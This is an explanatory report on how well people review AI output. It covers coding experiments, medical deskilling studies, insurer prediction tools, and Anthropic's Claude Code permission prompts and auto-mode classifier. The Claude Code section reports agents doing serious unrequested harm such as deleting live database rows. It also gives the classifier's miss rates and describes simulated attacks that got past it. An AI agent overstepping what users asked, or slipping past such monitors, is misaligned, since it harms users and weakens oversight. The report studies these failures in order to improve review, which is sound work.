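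Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. (One person did nothing on their last task.) They missed the other 43, but relied on the required checks alone in only six of those cases. In 23 they checked in a general way, perhaps by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In five they investigated a plausible problem that wasn't there. In another five they produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A manager reading a log of these sessions would have seen extra checks in 37 of the 43 cases.

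The participants' confidence was also a poor indicator of whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 missed cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, and they were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. The time they spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although part of the difference may be the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it.

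Skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. If that holds more widely, companies can't count on staff becoming good reviewers just by using AI agents.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. This result is the most relevant to gradual adoption, because it suggests that a single success can undo the effect of a warning, but it is also among the least certain. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. If participants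 had fixed two of the 11, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level in a standard test that treats each task as independent. Across all silent defects, participants fixed 39% before a visible failure and 40% after one.

The overall detection rate also depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Participants caught the billing defect 75% of the time, but only 8% caught one that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. With so few people and tasks, the overall figure of 39% is weak evidence of how many errors programmers miss at work. The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted to checking less for that reason. But the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of every six tasks, which should have made people suspicious. Errors at work are usually rarer, and reviewers may be less alert to them.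 Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the requests an AI agent shows its user before acting, had 1,053 testers, so sample size is less of a concern.

The experiment also did not find that people check less over time. Participants did better in the second round, even after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. They were no more likely to make additional checks, but their checks were better targeted, and they recognised 54% of the defects, up from 31%. Between the rounds, the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had done. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, decided there might be traps and looked harder. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but reviewers may also improve when they learn what they missed, which few reviewers at work are told.

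### Making reviewers answer for their checks

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) tested whether people check AI output more carefully when they have to answer for it. Its six experiments had 1,370 participants in total. One experiment involved 160 people who worked in retail, about a quarter of whom had more than ten years' experience.

The retail workers played an analyst preparing a report on customer feedback. They had details of customer reviews and an AI-written summary with the false claim that customers liked the colour options, which nobody had mentioned. Some read instructions that made them strongly accountable for checking the summary, while others read instructions that asked less of them. Those who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency, and people with higher scores were more likely to approve the false summary. Years of experience in retail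 made no significant difference.

In another experiment, participants reviewed four social media posts that AI had written for a clothes shop. Two were accurate, one falsely claimed that the shop was open around the clock, and one falsely promised free delivery on every order. Participants in the more accountable group had to verify everything and justify their decisions to a manager, while the rest could send the posts to the client after a basic check. More complacent people were more likely to approve the two false posts, but no more likely to approve the true ones. This is what one would expect if they were failing to check, since people who were simply inclined to approve posts would have approved more of the true ones too.

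These results make accountability a promising but unproven remedy. Le and Kunz could randomly assign the instructions but not complacency, so people who are careless for some other reason might both score high on complacency and approve false statements. In the social media experiment, feeling less accountable had no significant effect on approving the false posts beyond its link with complacency. Each participant also read about an imaginary job and did it only once. In a real job, a manager's demand for justification might become less effective over time as employees learn which explanations the manager accepts.

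Le and Kunz also found that complacency was less likely to lead people to act on wrong AI output when they were accountable for the outcome than when they were accountable for following the right process. This fits the behaviour of the programmers, who usually did some additional check and still missed the defect. If a company rewards people for completing a review step, they may complete it without finding the errors.

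Companies often can't judge reviewers by outcomes when the harm falls on someone else. A shop that wrongly advertises that it is open at midnight soon hears from customers who find it closed. But an employer rarely learns that a rejected applicant would have been excellent, so it can't hold the recruiter responsible for the mistake. The employer may be able to observe only how the recruiter reviews applications, unless it adds test cases with known answers.

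### Losing the skill to check

The most direct test of Bainbridge's warning about fading skills comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the live video. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of the research, reports that randomised trials have consistently found that doctors detect more adenomas with the software, especially very small ones. It is less clear whether this prevents deaths from cancer.

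A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined how experienced doctors performed without AI after getting used to it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the figures. The study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145.

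The fall was too large to be plausibly due to chance, but something other than AI use could have caused it. The researchers compared two periods and had no control group of doctors who never used AI. The patients might have differed between the periods, or detection might vary with the season or have been falling already. Three months on each side is too short to tell. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for several other factors.

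*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after they stopped. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
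|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors were no better or worse afterwards than at the start. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed between phases. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps in the last phase than in the first, five found more and two stayed about the same.

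Pedersen and colleagues suggest how both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss might therefore come from a habit that wears off once doctors stop using the software. That would make it more like complacency than forgetting how to find a polyp. It would still matter to a patient whose doctor normally has the software but is working without it that day.

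The Norwegian result is too weak to rule out a lasting loss of skill. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The less experienced doctors were also gaining general experience during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Even for them, the range of plausible results included a fall of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish study counted adenomas, whereas the Norwegian one counted polyps that the doctors themselves estimated to be above a certain size.

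Both groups of researchers could look for a loss of skill because hospitals recorded what doctors found and the doctors did some procedures without AI. If every recruiter in a company always uses the ranking software, the company would have to ask them to assess some applications unaided to make a similar comparison. Bainbridge proposed that plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. This would help preserve their skill and show whether they still had it.

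### Planting errors to measure review

The researchers had planted the defects, so they could measure the programmers' detection rate. A company can do the same by inserting known mistakes into realistic output, mixing the altered cases into its reviewers' normal work and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also has to remove any planted errors they miss before someone acts on them.

Suppose an insurer plants 50 errors among its claims over three months, and reviewers catch 20 of them (40%). In the same period they catch 60 real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the software made about 150 real errors and the reviewers missed about 90. With only 50 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 54%, which would put the total between about 110 and 230. This range is wide, but it is much more useful than knowing only that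 reviewers found 60.

The weak point is the assumption that planted errors resemble real ones. A company might conclude that its reviewers catch three-quarters of all errors if it planted only mistakes like the billing defect, or almost none if it planted only mistakes like the timetable defect. Copying errors found in past work is probably the fairest approach, but it leaves out the kinds of error that nobody has ever caught.

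Unless a company plants known errors to test its reviewers, complacency can make software look better than it is. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions a month and gets 80 of them wrong. At first reviewers catch half the errors, so the company records 40. A year later the reviewers have grown used to the software and catch only a quarter, so the company records 20. A manager could reasonably report that the software's error rate has halved, though it hasn't changed, and may then decide that the software needs less review. If the company had planted 100 errors each time, it would have seen its reviewers catch about 50 at first and about 25 a year later.

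Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Her warning is a good reason not to fill a reviewer's queue with false cases. Measuring a detection rate takes fewer false cases, and the company can tell reviewers afterwards which errors it planted so that they don't blame the software. This feedback might help reviewers improve, as it may have done for the programmers between rounds. But if reviewers' alertness fades after one correct task, an occasional planted error will not keep them alert for long.

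### When less checking makes sense

Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed had good reasons to check less. Checking takes time, and most of what they checked was fine. A company that cares only about its own costs should check a decision when:

error rate × chance of catching the error × the company's loss from an error > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs $5 and catches half of all errors. Each error that gets through costs the company $200 and costs other people $1,800. At an error rate of 5%, the average check saves the company 0.05 × 0.5 × $200 = $5, which is what it costs. Below that rate, the company saves money by not checking. If we count everyone's losses, an error costs $2,000, and checks remain worthwhile until the error rate falls to 0.5%, because 0.005 × 0.5 × $2,000 is also $5.

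| Error rate | Average saving to company per check | Average saving to everyone per check | Does a $5 check pay for the company? | Is it worthwhile overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $8.00 | $80 | Yes | Yes |
| 2% | $2.00 | $20 | No | Yes |
| 0.2% | $0.20 | $2 | No | No |

When a company's error rate is 0.2%, reviewers who only glance at the output are not complacent in any useful sense, because careful checks would cost more than they saved. At error rates between 0.5% and 5%, a company that stops checking acts in its own interest but leaves society as a whole worse off. The four lenders that dropped their reviews were in this position. Better training would not change their decision unless it made checks much cheaper or more effective, because they had not misjudged their own interests.

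Complacency widens this range. If reviewers become careless and catch only 10% of errors, checks are worthwhile for the company only when the error rate is above 25%, and for society only when it is above 2.5%. Poor review can therefore give a company a sound financial reason to abolish review, even when good review would have been worth the money.

A company can also apply the rule correctly but use the wrong error rate. In the earlier example, the software got 8% of decisions wrong, but reviewers caught only half the errors and so reported a rate of 4%. If a check costs $5 and an error costs the company $200, checking is worthwhile because each check saves $8 on average. But if the company uses the reported 4% as the error rate, it will calculate a saving of only $4 and stop checking. It would then lose money as well as harm other people, and it would no longer have reviewers' reports from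 which to discover the mistake.

Better software can still produce more errors in total if companies use it for many more decisions. Suppose a company uses software for 1,000 decisions a month, with an error rate of 8%. The error rate then falls to 2%, and the company expands its use to 100,000 decisions a month. Monthly errors rise 25-fold, from 80 to 2,000. Uncaught errors rise 50-fold, from 40 to 2,000, because the company checked every decision and caught half the errors when the rate was 8%, but has no financial reason to check at 2%. The monthly cost to people outside the company rises from $72,000 to $3.6 million.

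Yet each person is safer than before, because the chance that a decision contains an uncaught error has fallen from 4% to 2%. Whether the expansion is bad depends on what would have happened to the other 99,000 people. If a less accurate human process would have handled their cases, the software may have prevented harm. If nobody would have made those decisions, the errors are new, and one has to weigh them against whatever the decisions achieved.

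Like the lenders, this company could still check a random sample to see whether its software was getting worse. Checking 1,000 of its 100,000 monthly decisions would cost $5,000. At an error rate of 2%, reviewers who catch half the errors would find about ten. If the rate went back up to 8%, they would find about 40, and the company would know to start checking everything again. But if the rate only doubled to 4%, they would find about 20. The company would then still save money by leaving the other 99,000 decisions unchecked, even though each additional check would save people $40 on average.

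## Permission prompts in a coding agent

Anthropic, an AI company, sells a coding agent called Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Most of these actions are harmless, but a wrong command can delete work, publish private code or shut down a service customers use. Claude Code therefore used to show a permission prompt before every file edit and command.

Permission prompts are a strict form of human review because the action waits until a person clicks. They are also a good place to test whether people keep checking. Anthropic could see how users answered the prompts, and it later planted a dangerous command to see how many people noticed.

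### From human approval to automated review

In February 2026 the prompts were still the default, but many users had turned them off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. The rise may partly reflect growing trust and partly people finding a setting they would have wanted from the start.

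Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The reasons for the interruptions only partly support that interpretation. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and who weren't necessarily watching for dangerous commands.

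In March, Anthropic released auto mode, an optional feature in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user (Help Net Security, *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, 2026). The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets permission prompts again.

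Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August. On 22 October the company announced that it would become the default in most of its other Claude apps a week later, on the same plans. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Automated review went from an optional preview to the default in under eight months.

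### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic justified the change partly by noting that users approved 97% of permission prompts (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The company took this as a sign that many users were approving them by reflex, but acknowledged that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

The second point makes the 97% approval rate hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 prompts include ten dangerous commands. One user reads every prompt and refuses the ten dangerous commands and 20 harmless ones that they don't want. Another refuses 30 prompts at random without reading any. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the second user has about a three-in-four chance of approving all ten dangerous commands. The approval rate alone would prove that people were missing dangerous commands only if more than 3% of the prompts were dangerous.

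Users were much more likely to reject plans, in which the agent sets out how it intends to do a whole task. They rejected 39% of plans, so people don't approve everything Claude Code proposes. But a programmer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so we can't use the gap between 39% and 3% to work out how many commands people should have refused.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for permission prompts at 93% in March. The rise to 97% by August could mean that users had become more careless, that the agent had improved, or that the group of people still answering prompts had changed. By the summer, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

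Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These self-reports are consistent with complacency, but measuring how much people miss requires a test with planted errors.

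### One dangerous command for each tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the company that had recruited the testers recorded whether they approved it.

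Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, the testers caught few of the commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have been barely safer than using auto mode alone. The testers refused about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, which would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

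Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline supports the claim that reviewers check less over time. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues supports it less directly, since its programmers improved between rounds. But the decline explains only a small part of the testers' failure, because more than four in five missed the dangerous command even early in a session.

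Fatigue may also not explain the whole decline. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose where the command appeared, or how many testers had already answered 50 prompts. If hasty testers answer more prompts, they would make up more of the later group, and detection would fall even if nobody's attention changed. The experiment measured single sessions, so it doesn't show what happens over months of use.

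With 1,053 testers, chance could plausibly move the overall detection rate by only about two percentage points. The artificial setting is a bigger concern. The testers were not working on their own projects or risking their own files, so some may have cared less about a destructive command than they would at work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic ran the comparison, built the classifier and sells the product, and no outside group has repeated the experiment.

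### Why other experiments found better detection

People have done much better in two independent experiments. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

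In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests.

The tasks and participants differed too much for a direct comparison with Anthropic's 13.6%, but one likely reason for the gap is how often something was wrong. In these two experiments, participants should have refused between a third and a half of the actions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one planted command among possibly dozens of ordinary ones. Real work is closer to Anthropic's design in this respect, so the lower figure may be the better guide to ordinary use.

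The design of the prompt also matters. Some of Hossain's volunteers saw the user's original instructions, the relevant earlier steps and a sentence stating the action's overall effect. They refused 76% of the unsafe requests. They also refused 14% of the safe ones, up from 8%, and their median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. At that pace, reviewing 100 prompts a day would take a programmer about 55 minutes instead of 27. Each version of the prompt had only 20 volunteers, but the result suggests that some apparent complacency is due to a lack of information.

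Problems with user review have also contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving AI agents and users' files, and found that such problems contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts. In 31, some of which may overlap with the 80, the prompt showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files. Even an attentive user can approve a destructive command if the prompt doesn't show what it will do.

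In Yan's study, reducing the number of prompts did not make people noticeably more alert. In one version, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions and left people to decide the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven. The study took about 11 minutes, however, which is probably too short for fatigue to build up in either group.

### Harmful actions in real sessions

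Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

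These percentages don't measure the risk of an ordinary session, because they leave out how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. The same percentages would then mean 63 harmful sessions in manual mode and 72 in auto mode. Anthropic has not published the numbers needed to rule this out.

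People also choose the mode to suit the work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching out of auto mode for his most sensitive work and checking each action by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more of the tasks that could cause serious harm, and manual approval will look worse than it is. The production data are consistent with the experiment, but they are much weaker evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

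### What automated review gains and loses

In the experiment, auto mode let through 116 dangerous commands and the testers let through 910. A company that switched to auto mode would therefore need to run almost eight times as many risky actions before the same number got through. Anthropic says auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more code changes. Code changes aren't a direct measure of risky actions, but there is no sign of an eightfold rise in that figure. Auto mode would also add review to the quarter of sessions that had started with checks bypassed, where there had been almost none.

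Developers can also test and improve an automated reviewer, which is difficult to do with thousands of separate users. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, ran simulated attacks against auto mode and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across the attacks, including some Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so neither figure is an error rate for normal use.

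Automated review also leaves a useful record, because a blocked action comes with a reason that people can check later. Gusto found that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May contained a block, and Vorwerck presents this as evidence that auto mode is effective. But a count of blocks, like a count of approvals, doesn't show how many of the decisions were correct. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous and the classifier caught 89% of those, it would block about nine dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones in every 10,000.

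In the March tests, the classifier also allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a different kind of miss, in which auto mode allowed commands that the user had requested but that had harmful, unrequested side effects.

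Those 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Anthropic's staff now use auto mode by default, so they have fewer chances to see and refuse individual actions. Unless the company replaces this source of examples, it will find it harder to learn about mistakes that only a person would recognise. This is probably the best argument for keeping people in routine review. The few commands they catch do little to prevent harm directly, but they can reveal what the automated reviewer gets wrong.

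Relying on one classifier also means that a flaw in it affects everyone who uses it, whereas two tired programmers may miss different commands. Anthropic can correct such a flaw for everyone at once if someone finds it. The programmer Willison was unconvinced by auto mode at its launch because AI-based protections are not deterministic, so they may not give the same answer every time. Fixed rules avoid that problem, and Anthropic lets companies add some that the classifier can't override, but nobody can write a rule for every harmful action in advance.

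Users who wanted to supervise more closely have had few good options. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compared commercial agents with designs proposed by researchers, found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often an AI reviewer over which users had little or no control. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of practitioners wanted lasting records or audit logs of what their agents had done. Such records would let people review finished work, which suits actions they can undo. Anthropic reported that only 0.8% of actions on its service for developers who build their own agents appeared to be irreversible. But that is still about 8,000 of the roughly one million actions in its sample, and people who review a log afterward can't take back an email that has already reached a customer.

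In February Anthropic argued that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an interest in that conclusion, since its agent now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. But its experiment supports the point about prompts, because all 1,053 sessions would have complied with such a rule, including the 910 in which the tester approved the dangerous command. A regulator could instead require companies to measure and publish the share of dangerous actions their review catches, whether a person or a machine does the reviewing.

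This problem was easier to notice than many others. Programmers often suffer the damage themselves, and they complained about the prompts, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to investigate. Even so, its February study covered people who had joined since September 2025, so users had been answering prompts for more than ten months before Anthropic published a detection rate. No user could have worked out that rate from their own clicks.

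One benefit of the gradual rollout was that Anthropic had about five months to test auto mode before making it the default in Claude Code. Less evidence supports the later expansion to other apps, including Cowork, which people use for office tasks. Anthropic says its published data are specific to Claude Code. A mistake in a contract or a message to a client may also be much harder to spot afterwards than a mistake in code, which programmers can usually run to see whether it works.

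## A prediction tool in health insurance

When a health insurer wrongly refuses to pay for care, the patient suffers and the insurer saves money, whereas a programmer who approves a bad command often suffers the damage personally. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest American health insurer, faces a lawsuit alleging that it let a prediction tool called nH Predict decide when to stop paying for elderly patients' care. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

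The patients had Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum for each member, so the insurer gains when it spends less on care. According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the average stay in a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after leaving hospital, cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, while thirty days of home nursing visits cost about $1,907. Nursing homes have the opposite incentive, and for decades some kept patients longer than necessary because they could bill for it. A tool that predicts when people can safely go home therefore has a legitimate use.

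### What nH Predict does

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, described how the tool works. It uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities to find similar people in a database of 6 million patients. It then estimates how well the patient will recover, what care they will need and on what date they will be ready to leave. naviHealth, the company that owns the tool, began working for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought the company in May 2020.

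An insurer first decides whether to pay for a patient's admission to a nursing facility, and later decides when to stop paying. The lawsuit is mainly about the decision to stop. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of how its staff make that decision. Care coordinators, typically nurses or therapists, use nH Predict to plan for the patient's return home and to help choose when to review the case. A coordinator can extend coverage but can't refuse it. Doubtful cases go to a medical director, a physician who applies Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. According to the filing, there are about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

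### How a guide could become a target

Even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate, the estimate can affect who loses coverage. Suppose two patients are recovering equally slowly, and the tool projects a stay of 14 days for one and 24 for the other. If the coordinator schedules reviews around those projections, a physician may consider ending the first patient's coverage ten days before the second's. The first patient would then be at greater risk of losing coverage even if the physician ignored the projection.

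In an interview with Weissmann (2024), in *Attack of the Medicare Machines*, STAT's Herman said employees had described the tool as a first guess before the purchase and as close to binding afterwards. Performance goals that employees shared with STAT called for keeping patients' total days within 3% of the tool's projections in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. For ten patients projected to need ten days each, that meant a total of no more than 103 days in 2022 and 101 in 2023. One former case manager told STAT that the company fired her partly for missing the 1% target and partly for late paperwork. UnitedHealth disputes that staff had to follow the tool, and no court has ruled on what the documents mean.

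A target for the total number of days leaves only a little room for individual judgement. If one of the ten patients stays 13 days, the other nine have to leave after a combined 88 days instead of their projected 90, whether or not they are ready.

Such a target would also make the tool look accurate. If staff keep stays within 1% of the projections, projected and actual stays will match closely, whatever the patients needed. Data from past patients have a similar problem. Ziad Obermeyer, who builds medical algorithms, told STAT that some of those patients left because they couldn't pay or had poor insurance. A tool that learns from their stays will treat them as normal recoveries.

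The employees' account may overstate how much the purchase changed. In June 2019, when naviHealth had a different owner, the tool projected that an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, although she couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom alone. Two days earlier, according to records that Ross and Herman obtained, a naviHealth medical director had cited the projection when arguing that she no longer qualified for coverage. A federal judge later ruled that she was owed the money. The case doesn't show what happened to UnitedHealth's members.

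If STAT's account is right, this is a poor example of automation complacency, because some coordinators told the reporters they could see patients weren't ready to leave. Le and Kunz's experiments suggested that people check AI output more carefully when they are held accountable for it, but these employees were held accountable for departing from the software's projection.

### The lawsuit

STAT began its investigation after a nursing home operator complained to Herman in November 2022, and published its first article in March 2023. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients filed *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth's insurance business paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. The families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians'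 judgement.

On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reported that two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. These survived because UnitedHealth's coverage documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In June 2025 Tunheim confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of those documents. The court will therefore consider whether UnitedHealth kept its promise, and could decide the case without determining how often nH Predict was wrong.

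On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, some dating back to January 2017. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's summary, they include:

- policies and training materials for decisions about care after hospital
- documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict
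- the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth
- performance reviews and pay data for coordinators and medical directors
- records of its internal AI review board.

The court refused to order disclosure of the tool's source code, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The performance reviews may well be more useful, because the code could show how the tool arrives at 17 days but not what happens to an employee who thinks the patient needs 25.

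*Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (Hilton, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth received an extension to 29 April and had produced more than 60,000 pages by the start of that month. The public may not see these pages unless the case goes to trial. In late October, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, described the case as still moving towards a decision on whether the plaintiffs can represent everyone affected. UnitedHealth calls the allegations unfounded and says that only medical directors, not AI, make coverage decisions. Another insurer, Humana, faces a similar suit over the same tool.

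Cigna is defending a suit over a different system, PxDx, which allegedly let its doctors reject claims in batches, at about one claim a second. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent 3 million people. Cigna has said that PxDx checks billing codes for common, low-cost procedures after patients have had them, so it doesn't deny anyone care.

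### What the Senate investigation found

The Senate subcommittee's Democratic staff obtained figures that insurers do not have to publish. The figures cover requests for admission to three kinds of facility. A request counts as denied if UnitedHealth's insurance business initially refused it.

| Year | All three | Skilled nursing facilities | Rehabilitation hospitals | Long-term acute care hospitals |
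|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% |
| 2020 | 10.9% | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| 2021 | 16.3% | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% |
| 2022 | 22.7% | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% |

The rise in denials is weak evidence about nH Predict, although it is large and well documented. UnitedHealth says the tool didn't decide admissions and that the company doesn't use it for the two kinds of hospital. Denials rose by about 52,000 between 2019 and 2022, and roughly two-fifths of the increase involved those hospitals. If UnitedHealth is right about where it used the tool, something else, such as stricter policies or pressure to cut costs, must explain that part of the rise.

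Humana had also been a naviHealth customer since 2017, yet its denial rate for requests for skilled nursing facility care fell from 7.1% in 2019 to 6.3% in 2022. The third insurer in the investigation, CVS, denied more of these requests than UnitedHealth in every year. Evidently, an insurer could use naviHealth without a surge in denials, and denying a lot of care did not require nH Predict.

Some evidence casts doubt on the company's denial that the tool had any role in admissions, though. Notes in a January 2022 presentation described a coordinator using nH Predict to determine where a hospital patient should go next. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the notes were wrong if they implied that the tool decided admissions. In its 2026 filing, the company says that coordinators haven't used the tool in any part of admission reviews since May 2023, which suggests that some did so earlier.

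The Senate subcommittee also found that in early 2021 UnitedHealth tested another system, which approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. Staff worked faster and denied more requests. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be true, but reviewers may also become more willing to deny a request after software has declined to approve it. Independent doctors could have told the two explanations apart by re-examining the extra denials.

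### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The Lokken complaint alleges that nH Predict has a known error rate of 90%. That figure is the approximate share of appealed denials that were reversed. But the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, as AIS Health's *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care* (2023) reported.

Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials. Twenty patients appeal and 18 of them win, so 90% of appeals succeed. If every appeal reaches the right answer, all of the following are possible:

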